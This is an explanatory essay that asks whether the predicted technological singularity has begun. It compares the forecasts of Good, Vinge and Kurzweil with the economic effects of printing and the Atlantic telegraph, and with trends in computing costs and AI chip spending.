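# The Singularity compared with past information technology explosions: has the predicted acceleration begun?

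## What did the singularity theorists predict?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technology changes so fast that people can no longer foresee human affairs or carry them on as before. Mathematicians proposed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, when electronic computers were new, and its popular forms come from two essays published in 1993 and 2001. Computers doubled in power repeatedly over those decades, and in 2026 several leaders of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun. Judging that claim requires knowing what the earlier writers predicted, and their predictions differed.

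The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) defines it as a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. The function 1/x does this as x approaches zero.

The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in one sentence of an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and one of the founders of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that both seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers tend to attribute the phrase to von Neumann, though Ulam does not make clear which of them used it. The sentence gives no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines,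 although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata.

Since the remark doesn't specify a cause, ordinary growth in computing, medicine or transport could fulfil its first half. The second half would be fulfilled only if basic arrangements such as work, schooling or government stopped functioning in recognisable form within a short time. It is unclear how much of this would be enough, which makes the remark hard to refute.

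### Machines that design machines

The British statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) predicted that the main difficulty would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton or better. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Medicine and other fields would then make giant strides every month. In a note, Good defined "explosive" as far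 faster than had ever occurred before in any science. He guessed the date would be 1978.

The best-known version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

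The argument has a gap. By definition, the machine outdoes human designers, but this does not guarantee that each new generation will find the next improvement as large or as quick as the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), used the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction to explain the missing condition, which is that each improvement must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is below one, the process dies down, even with machines doing all the design.

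Ordinary growth in computing would not fulfil Good's prediction. In 1962 he described an outcome that would fall short of it, in which people might have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful". These would search large stores of information, transform scientific research and trading, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He thought the odds were against this outcome. By his distinction, a computer a million times faster than its predecessors would not fulfil the prediction if people had done all the design. Evidence for the prediction would be a machine that designs its successor, followed by a successor that does the same work better, with progress faster than anything human designers had managed.

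### A future beyond prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, argued that the explosion would limit how far people could foresee the future. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

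Vinge's argument rests on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. Vinge called this transition a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

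He saw four routes to it:

- computers that "wake up" as superhuman intelligences
- large networks that do so together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on the steady curve of hardware progress. But he did not count ordinary growth in computing as the Singularity. He read von Neumann as thinking of normal progress, whereas his own definition required superhuman minds. Without them, he held, the world would get only a "glut of technical riches", never properly absorbed.

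The second and third routes make this distinction less clear. Vinge thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he suspected that the Internet might lead to the singularity before anything else did. On a loose reading, a sufficiently well-connected office would count as superhuman. He expected the early symptoms to include automation of increasingly high-level jobs and the ever faster spread of new ideas. Radical ideas had once taken decades to enter the culture, and he now put the delay at about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination. Ordinary growth in computing could produce both symptoms, so neither is strong evidence of a singularity.

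Unpredictability is also hard to test, since forecasts often fail for ordinary reasons. A better test of Vinge's claim is whether minds beyond the human level drive progress, and whether progress then becomes much more rapid. If the Singularity never came, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing the next generation. The world would have some very powerful machines, but no superhuman intelligence would ever emerge, and people would probably see the period as a golden age. The period in which he expected the Singularity runs until the end of 2030.

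### Accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology, like biological evolution, uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. He added that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which makes the rate of exponential growth itself grow. He expected each method to run out of potential eventually and a new one to take over, continuing the trend. His main quantitative evidence was a curve of computing speed per dollar across the twentieth century.

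From this he drew his most quoted figure, that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The arithmetic works if the rate doubles every decade and one counts each decade at its closing rate. Ten years at twice the 2001 rate give 20 years of progress, ten more at four times the rate give 40, and five at eight times give another 40, so a century of progress takes 25 calendar years. Ten full decades add up to 20,460 years of progress, though a rate that rises smoothly gives closer to 15,000. The weak point is the unit, because a "year of progress", unlike computing per dollar, has no definition and no instrument measures it.

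*Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Kurzweil predicted that 2029 would bring an AI that can do everything a human can, and 2045 the singularity, when people will have merged with their machines and multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold. He defined the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it amounts to a rupture in human history. But he wrote that growth rates stay finite, with no mathematical discontinuity, and that the rupture exists from the limited perspective of people who can no longer keep up. A plain exponential curve never turns vertical, and its apparent bend moves when the time axis is lengthened or shortened, so the curve alone cannot date the singularity.

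Ordinary growth in computing comes closer to fulfilling Kurzweil's prediction than any of the others, since he offered that growth as evidence. But his law of accelerating returns also requires doubling times to keep getting shorter and new methods to take over when old ones run out. Doubling at a constant rate would support exponential growth but count against the predicted acceleration. Growth in computing speed cannot establish his predictions that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that humans will merge with it by 2045.

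### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. If a quantity x starts at x₀ and doubles every d years, then after t years

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

This becomes enormous but has a finite value at every date. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with the size of the quantity itself. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to x, so that the yearly increase is proportional to x², and the formula is

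x(t) = x₀ · T/(T − t)

As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and x goes to infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

In a well-known illustration posted to a mailing list in 1996, Yudkowsky supposed that computing power doubles every two years because human researchers need two years of work per doubling. If computers take over the research, the first doubling still takes two years, but the researchers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit within 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, whereas a constant doubling time allows only finitely many in any finite period. The hyperbolic formula with T = 4 passes through every step.

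A quantity can double faster and faster without ever becoming infinite. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third two-thirds of a year, and the nth 2/n years. The total time grows without limit as the doublings continue, so there is no date at which the quantity becomes infinite. This pattern is close to the "double" exponential growth that Kurzweil described. The table gives the years needed to reach each level, starting from 1.

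| Level reached | Every doubling takes 2 years | The nth doubling takes 2/n years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.67 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 4.17 | 3.75 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 5.86 | 3.996 |
| about 1 million | 40 | 7.20 | just under 4 |

No real machine could follow the last column to its end, because physical limits would stop it. The economist Robin Hanson (1996), replying on the same list, objected to an earlier step in the argument. He said that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the step from faster researchers to faster doublings needed a more detailed argument. Yudkowsky (1998) later said that the example illustrated positive feedback but was not a plausible situation, because nothing justified an endless run of doublings that each took the same amount of research time, and because it left out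 gains in intelligence as opposed to speed.

Chess is a good test case for Hanson's first objection. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) pointed out that the playing strength of chess computers, measured by Elo rating, rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while the computing capacity behind them grew exponentially. So exponential growth in what goes into an AI system can yield merely linear growth in what comes out. But this result depends partly on the choice of scale. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%, and each 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential in odds. A logarithmic scale would not remove a mathematical singularity, because the logarithm of a hyperbolic curve still goes to infinity on the same date.

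### Three meanings, and the present

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay sorted the predictions into three schools: Kurzweil's "accelerating change," Vinge's "event horizon," and Good's "intelligence explosion." The schools' modest claims support one another, but their stronger versions conflict. The modest claims are that technology helps create better technology, that smarter minds would make the future strange, and that smarter minds could build still smarter ones. The conflict appears when someone extends today's computing trend to 2099. This assumes that the future after superhuman AI is predictable, which contradicts Vinge, and that such AI would not speed up the trend, which contradicts Good.

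The announcements of 2026 mix these meanings. In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained this milestone as technology that can improve itself, which is Good's criterion. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that he didn't believe the threshold had been met and didn't think Altman believed it either. According to Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained* (2026), Russell pointed to Altman's own expectation that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted Vinge in his lecture *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) but relied mainly on AI's new results in mathematics and other sciences. Clark expected science as a whole to speed up, a claim about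 acceleration that could prove true even if people still chose the problems and designed the machines.

Fast growth alone cannot show who is right, because different types of curve can look the same at first. All three columns of the table begin with the same two years, and two of them still agree after the second doubling. Computing has been doubling for decades. Its present growth, now including AI, could be the early part of the curve that Good and his successors predicted, or a different curve that can keep doubling for a very long time without ever becoming the one they predicted.

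## What happened when writing, printing and the telegraph spread?

Writing, printing and the telegraph each made it much easier to store, copy or send information, and enough time has passed to see what followed. For each, we need to separate how fast information grew, how fast the economy or science changed, and how long that change took. Information sometimes grew very fast, but the economic effects were smaller and, for printing, hard to find at all.

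Writing is the hardest case to measure, because nobody counted the first texts and no written record exists of the economy before them. It let a discovery outlive its discoverer and reach people who could not have made it themselves. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's example that millions of people have learned the alphabet who could never have invented it. Writing spread slowly, though, as long as people copied by hand. The economic historian Gregory Clark, whose figures Our World in Data reports, estimated that a scribe copied about 3,000 words of plain text a day, so one Bible took 136 days.

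### Books before and after the press

In *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, Buringh and Van Zanden (2009) estimated how many books Western Europe produced over thirteen centuries, including the medieval period. For manuscripts, they started from a sample of known copies and corrected for the places and periods it underrepresents. For printed books, they counted titles in library catalogues and multiplied by a typical print run. The table shows their totals as reproduced in Vikidia's *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800*. The last two columns are calculated from those totals, with manuscripts and printed books added together.

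| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books | Growth on the previous century | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | 0.77 million | none | 3.6-fold | 54 years |
| 13th | 1.76 million | none | 2.3-fold | 84 years |
| 14th | 2.75 million | none | 1.6-fold | 156 years |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million | 6.4-fold | 37 years |
| 16th | very few | 217 million | 12.4-fold | 28 years |
| 17th | very few | 532 million | 2.4-fold | 77 years |
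| 18th | very few | 984 million | 1.8-fold | 113 years |

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. In 1550 alone, Western Europe produced about 3 million books, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* fits one exponential curve to the centuries before printing and another to those after it, and finds that the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. The two curves don't show that growth slowed within the print era, a pattern close to the reverse of hyperbolic growth. Growth was fastest in the sixteenth century, and by the eighteenth, book output was doubling more slowly than it had in the twelfth, when scribes copied books by hand.

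The numbers are rough. AI Impacts considers the manuscript estimates very fragile because they depend on so many corrections. The sixteenth-century jump looks larger than it was because printers were at work for only half of the fifteenth century. The later slowdown may be partly an artefact of counts that omit pamphlets and serial publications and assume modest print runs even for 1800, when some Bibles and schoolbooks ran to more than 100,000 copies. Still, these problems would have to be very large to turn the slowdown into an acceleration.

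Prices followed a similar pattern. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports that the real price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Dutch book prices then took three centuries to halve.

The cost of copying fell much further than the price of books. In Florence in 1483, the Ripoli press charged three florins for 1,025 copies of a translation of Plato's *Dialogues*, while a scribe charged one florin for a single copy. The press was therefore 341 times cheaper per copy, but book prices fell only about threefold over the same half-century. Part of the difference probably comes from costs that the press did little to reduce. Paper stayed expensive, and a full set of printing equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years.

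Printing had a feedback loop. Cheaper books made it more worthwhile to learn to read, new readers bought more books, and larger sales let printers lower their prices again. But this loop worked by adding readers, without much improvement in the presses, which changed little between 1500 and 1800. Printers also helped spread their own craft. Casting metal type had been a trade secret until 1540, when Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia* gave the earliest known published account of it. More people could then build presses, though the presses were not noticeably better.

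### What the press did to cities

If printing transformed the economy, the effect should appear in output or income. Economists who looked at whole economies found none, and Gregory Clark called the effect "unmeasurably small". A conventional explanation is that bookmaking was a tiny industry. Dittmar thought the benefits would lie outside that industry, in the skills and business methods that people learned from books. He compared cities because he expected these benefits to be local, since books were heavy, fragile and expensive to move. In the late 1500s, carrying books about 360 kilometres could add 20% to their price.

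Printers had set up presses in 205 European cities by 1500, about one in nine of the historic cities in the countries Dittmar studied. City incomes are mostly unknown for this period, so he used population instead. Deaths outnumbered births in cities then, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants, who tended to go where wages and opportunities were good. He controlled for other likely causes of growth, including ports, navigable rivers, universities, political capitals and the city's initial size.

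His main finding is that cities with early presses grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. In the main regression, the advantage is 0.19 log points, so a city with an early press ended the century about 21% larger than it would have without one. The same cities had no significant advantage between 1400 and 1500, before printing could have had much effect.

Printers may have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway. Dittmar therefore used distance from Mainz, where at first only a few men knew how to cast type. They and their apprentices carried the craft outward, so a city near Mainz was more likely to get a press early. Distance from Mainz had no significant relationship with city growth before printing. When Dittmar used only the differences in adoption explained by this distance, the estimated effect rose to 0.58 log points, or 78% over the century. The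 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from barely above zero to about 1.15. Dittmar also acknowledges that cities near Mainz may have had more to gain from printing than others did.

Ports account for most of the effect. Among cities that were not ports, those with early presses grew only slightly faster, and the difference could easily be chance. Among ports, those with early presses grew much faster, though there were only sixteen of them in the comparison. Dittmar attributes this to commercial education. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young people going into trade. Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494, and printers issued hundreds of merchants' manuals over the following decades. Merchants in ports could do more with these skills because transport by water was cheap.

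This is good evidence that printing mattered economically, but the effect was slow by modern standards. Over a hundred years, 0.19 log points is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year, and the larger estimate is about 0.6. Some of this growth may have reduced growth in the places that migrants left. Dittmar calculated that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of city growth in that century, depending on the estimate, but this assumes that the presses did not slow growth in cities without them. In a simple comparison of average growth, printing cities' advantage shrank from 20 percentage points by 1600 to 7 by 1800, partly because of war. Print helped to spread the Reformation, and the religious wars that followed emptied some of Germany's flourishing cities.

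Science took longer still. Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, in an article discussed in Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change* (2019), argue that movable type pushed Europe towards the scientific revolution and brought new forms of competition into its society. But Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues point out in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that formal science also depended on coffee houses, rapid mail, journals and peer review, which they date to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. If that is right, Europe had the printing press for at least 150 years before it had the institutions to turn cheap copies into organised research.

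### The Atlantic cable

The telegraph allows a cleaner test because a single cable suddenly changed the speed of news between two continents. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) studies its effect on cotton, then the most important good traded between the United States and Britain. Before the cable, merchants who bought cotton in New York and shipped it to Liverpool had to guess what price it would fetch there. Their latest news from Liverpool came by steamship and was usually about ten days old. *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (LSE Business Review, 2018) describes one episode in which demand had risen in England, but the New York market did not react until a ship brought the news on 9 October.

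The cable opened on 28 July 1866, after almost ten years of failures. One cable had snapped, another had worked for three weeks, and the *Boston Courier* had asked whether the project was a humbug. This uncertainty helped the study because traders could not predict when the connection would succeed, so they could not prepare for it. Steinwender collected daily prices, shipments and news reports from newspapers on both sides of the ocean for a year before and a year after the cable opened.

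The average delay in news between New York and Liverpool fell from 10.03 working days to 1.31. The price gap between the two cities narrowed by 35%, and its variance fell by 93%. Average cotton exports from New York to Liverpool rose from 460 to 632 bales a day. The Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, so the cotton trade's recovery might have produced some of these changes. Steinwender therefore controlled for the supply of cotton reaching New York, and also examined smaller variations in the delay, caused by bad weather that held up ships before the cable and occasional breaks in the line afterwards. In these cases too, the price gap varied more when news was older, which makes it hard to attribute the whole result to the recovery.

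She estimated the gain in efficiency at 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of it came from a steadier price gap, which meant that cotton was reaching Liverpool in the weeks when mills needed it. This is a large gain for one cable and one commodity, but it was a one-off that raised the level of efficiency without making it grow faster afterwards. News now travelled almost eight times faster, and cutting the remaining one-day delay would have added little because the cotton still had to cross the Atlantic by ship.

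Prices responded within the year, but other effects took longer. Traders developed organised cotton futures markets in the 1870s, and some historians think the telegraph also helped shipping companies fill their ships and manufacturers adopt foreign techniques. Steinwender's estimate excludes these later effects, so the total benefit was probably larger than 8%.

### Has the singularity already happened?

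The cable was a small part of what changed in the nineteenth century. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argues that these changes were the singularity. (In physics, a past light-cone contains every event that could have affected the present.) On this view, the singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918.

The statistician Shalizi makes the case with a list of changes. Technology grew exponentially, and nobody could predict where it would lead. Human life and social organisation changed profoundly, old limits of distance and time disappeared, and people came to live and work in close union with machines. Markets and modern bureaucracies emerged as vast systems for processing information and drew in more and more of the world. Shalizi considers these systems inhuman and not intelligent in any familiar sense, although they calculate constantly.

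Shalizi calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but it is useful for testing definitions. The industrial revolution fits Ulam's sentence of 1958 quite well, since human affairs did not continue as people had known them. It fits Vinge's version only if a market counts as a superhuman mind. It does not fit Good's version, because people designed the machines throughout. So even if Shalizi is right about the past, Good's intelligence explosion could still happen.

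The other difficulty is how long the change took. The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, the Singularity*, agrees that even in the oldest professions the rhythm of working life has become almost unrecognisable, but he spreads the transformation over two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010. Shalizi's own dating has also become less precise. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, he and the political scientist Henry Farrell write that the Singularity began two centuries ago and describe AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". A rupture lasting eight or ten generations is very different from the one Vinge expected within a few decades. Whether industrialisation at least broke the long-run trend of economic growth is a separate question, which depends on output data covering many centuries.

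In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay that he reposted twenty years later, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that such changes always seem slow to the people living through them. He calls language and writing singularities "of sorts", but says that the path to each was continuous and imperceptible to the people on it. In his view, only someone looking back from the new level can see a jump. He therefore expects life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary, even as something new develops.

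Kelly also points out that an exponential curve alone cannot be used to date a singularity, since a chart made in 1800 would have put it in 1800. This objection does not apply to hyperbolic growth, because its formula determines the date.

The historical record is evidence against the claim that people cannot perceive a transition from within. VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change* quotes Werner Rolewinck, who wrote around 1474, a quarter of a century after the first press, that printing had given the world "a treasure house of wisdom and knowledge, till now hidden from view". Two days after the Atlantic cable opened, the *New York Evening Post* predicted that it would tend to equalise prices, which is what Steinwender found. Kelly could answer that these writers saw a new tool and its immediate uses but missed the deeper change. Rolewinck, for example, gave no hint of religious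 war. This is a fair defence, but it makes the claim much weaker, since few people have ever foreseen the remote consequences of anything. The claim is most plausible for writing, but it cannot be checked there because anyone who could have recorded the arrival of writing was already writing.

Kelly also objects to the assumption that people can build a mind cleverer than their own, and that this mind could then do the same. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant, but it cannot build a mind cleverer than its own. The history of printing and the telegraph provides no evidence for or against the assumption, because neither technology required anyone to build a mind.

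### AI as a cultural and social technology

Farrell and colleagues argue in *Science* that AI should also be compared with earlier information technologies. They place large AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, in the same class as writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, and they think it is a mistake to treat the models as intelligent agents.

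The argument combines the ideas of cultural and social technologies. A cultural technology, such as print, changes how people pass on what they know. A social technology coordinates people by reducing a complicated situation to something they can use. The standard example is a market price, which is useful because it leaves out nearly everything. A buyer can act on the price of copper without knowing anything about mining. According to the article, large models do both. They compress enormous amounts of human text and images into statistical patterns, losing detail, and let people rearrange the result. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers during its training.

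Farrell and colleagues write that this classification implies a greater potential impact for AI, because print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But if AI resembles print, we would expect people to keep making the discoveries and change to come through new institutions over decades or longer.

The obvious reply is that writing, print and the telegraph stored and moved human thought but did not produce new results themselves. The Ripoli press, for example, could print 1,025 copies of Plato without adding a new dialogue. This reply draws on the article's premise that cultural technologies depend on people, who can form new ideas about the world, revise them against evidence and choose new goals. The article adds that without innovation there would be no point to imitation. Shalizi's 2025 essay says more bluntly that large models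 will give people access to stored intellect rather than creative intelligence. A machine that makes discoveries would therefore differ from print in the respect that the article treats as essential to a cultural technology.

The reply succeeds against Shalizi's stronger statement. AI has since produced new results in mathematics, and a proof nobody had found before is not stored intellect in any ordinary sense. Farrell and colleagues saw no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have such abilities. Their judgement that existing systems were very far from having them has held up poorly.

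The reply is weaker against the classification as a whole, because some of the older technologies in it did produce something new. Trading in a market produces a price that no trader knew beforehand. Scientists in a discipline together solve problems that none of them could solve alone, and Shalizi says in a note that markets, bureaucracies and democracies also do things no individual mind could. He was unsure whether large models would do the same, but said we might find out. A model could also reach a new result by combining ideas from different people's writing that nobody had put together. It would then be both a cultural technology and a source of discoveries, so arguing over which label is correct would settle very little.

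The reply does establish that the history of print is a poor guide to how fast discoveries could come. For four centuries after Gutenberg, new ideas still had to come from human readers, however many books there were, and the number of educated people grew slowly. Machines that have ideas of their own would loosen that limit. Other limits would remain, just as ships were still needed after the telegraph cable. The discoveries also might have nothing to do with AI, and Good's explosion requires discoveries about how to build better machines. An AI that proved theorems without improving its successor would not start one.

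## How fast has digital technology grown, and what drove it?

Western Europe's book output grew fastest in the sixteenth century, when it took about 28 years to double. The world's computing capacity doubled about every 18 months between 1986 and 2007. The predicted explosion requires the growth rate itself to rise, because a constant rate, however high, gives only exponential growth. People who believe the explosion is already under way often point to how fast computing has grown, but to test their claim we need to know whether the rate has risen and how much of the work behind the growth computers did themselves.

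### The world's devices from 1986 to 2007

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López (2011) estimated how much information all the world's devices could store, send and process. They tracked 60 analogue and digital technologies, from books and video cassettes to mobile phones and game consoles. Because the same text or picture takes up less space when compressed, they measured information as if the best compression software of 2007 had removed all redundancy, as Hilbert explained in Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps*. For computers, they counted the instructions per second the machines could carry out if they all ran all the time.

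The Technium's *The Amount of Information in the World* gives the resulting growth rates. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which gives the other two columns of the table.

| Capacity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Increase over 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 18 months | about 15,000 times |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 34 months | about 180 times |
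| Storage | 23% | 40 months | about 77 times |

Broadcasting grew only about as fast as the world economy.

In 2007, the world's general-purpose computers together carried out about as many instructions per second as one human brain fires nerve impulses. If that capacity grew 58% a year, it would match eight billion brains about fifty years later. Hilbert warned that this would not make the machines as intelligent as brains.

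Most of the growth came from better machines. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by …*, used slightly revised data to separate the effect of extra machines from that of better ones. The number of general-purpose computers rose by 8% a year and the capacity of the average machine by 49%. On a logarithmic scale, better machines account for about five-sixths of the growth in computing capacity. The contrast is sharper for storage, because the number of devices levelled off at 22 or 23 per person after 2000, while capacity kept rising by 28% a year.

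Growth rates varied more in the later paper than Hilbert suggested when he told Scientific American that they had been "pretty stable". General-purpose computing grew by 47% a year from 1986 to 1993, 82% from 1993 to 2000 and 56% from 2000 to 2007, so its growth rate did not rise steadily. Growth in telecommunication did speed up over the same periods, from 8% to 25% and then 56%, as phone networks went digital and broadband spread. Growth in the capacity of specialised chips inside other devices also sped up, from 70% to 87% and then 101%, mainly because of graphics processors. We would need a longer series than three seven-year averages to tell a lasting acceleration from a burst that follows a change of technology.

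### Has the growth rate risen?

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns requires the growth rate itself to rise. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he claimed that computing power per dollar took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years around 1950, and about one year by the time he was writing.

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides the longest data series on the growth of computing. It covers the prices and speeds of 253 ways of calculating, starting with pencil and paper. One unit of computer power on its scale is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. The cost of a unit fell about seven trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, with nearly all of the fall coming after a break in the trend around 1944. Before the Second World War, calculating technology had improved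 by around 3% a year, about as fast as the economy as a whole.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended this work to 2022, using processor chips instead of whole computers. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a recent figure for specialised AI chips. The studies report growth in different units, so the table converts each figure into the time it took for the cost of computing to halve.

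| Period | Hardware | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | whole computers | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | whole computers | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | whole computers | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | whole computers | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | whole computers | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | whole computers | 14 months |
| 2000–05 | main processors | 19 months |
| 2005–15 | main processors | 40 months |
| 2015–22 | main processors | 21 years |
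| 2006–15 | graphics processors | 25 months |
| 2015–22 | graphics processors | 44 months |
| 2023–26 | AI chips | 21 months |

The record up to 2006 partly supports Kurzweil. Computing costs halved about every 22 months between 1945 and 1980, and about every 13 months after that. But progress was uneven. In the early twentieth century, performance improved by 3% a year, which means it doubled about every 23 years, not every three. Progress then jumped in the 1940s, slowed for three decades and jumped again in the 1980s. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

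The trend reversed after about 2005. Progress in chips is usually described by Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. Later versions put the doubling time at 18 to 24 months. More transistors brought more speed without using more power because of Dennard scaling, the pattern that a chip's power consumption depended on its area and not on how many transistors it held. This pattern ended around 2004, the year of Kurzweil's remark. Chips with more transistors then ran hotter, so clock speeds stalled and manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead. Extra processors help with work that can be split into parts, but help less with a task that has to run in sequence.

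The 21-year halving time for main processors probably overstates the slowdown. Coyle and Hampton averaged four benchmarks, and on one of them costs rose after 2015, perhaps because demand from AI pushed up prices. Without that benchmark, the halving time is about eight years, still very slow by earlier standards. They date the slowdown only to the mid-2010s, but in their own estimates costs were already falling half as fast after 2005.

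Kurzweil could reply that he predicted a new method would take over as the old one ran out. Graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once and suit machine learning, kept getting cheaper while main processors stalled, but their progress slowed too. Coyle and Hampton combined the two kinds of chip into a single index and found that, even assuming GPUs spread quickly, the combined cost halved only every 44 months after 2015, compared with about every 18 months in 2000–05. AI chips have improved faster since 2023, though unevenly. Epoch AI found that their performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation. The average rate of improvement since 2023 is about the same as in the 1950s and 1960s.

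### AI chips and the money behind them

The total computing power available for AI has grown much faster than its price has fallen. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures this total in "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia chip most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can perform twice as many low-precision operations per second as an H100 counts as two. The measure is based on chips' rated performance, and for most individual chips the range of uncertainty spans a factor of about two.

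Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) lists a 2.6-fold increase in the total in the year to mid-2026. Another Epoch measure, which estimates how much AI-agent work the chips could handle, rose 4.6-fold in that year.

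This is far above the 58% a year that Hilbert and López found, but the percentage rate has fallen. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The comparison with Hilbert and López is also a little unfair, because they counted all general-purpose computers, whereas AI chips are a new category that started small and can grow very fast without changing the total much.

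Growth now comes more from higher spending than from better chips. An increase of 2.5 times is roughly 1.5 times the performance per dollar multiplied by 1.7 times the dollars. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it kept growing by 70% a year, it would equal today's world output in about nine years. Epoch AI concludes that computing cannot keep growing at recent rates for long unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

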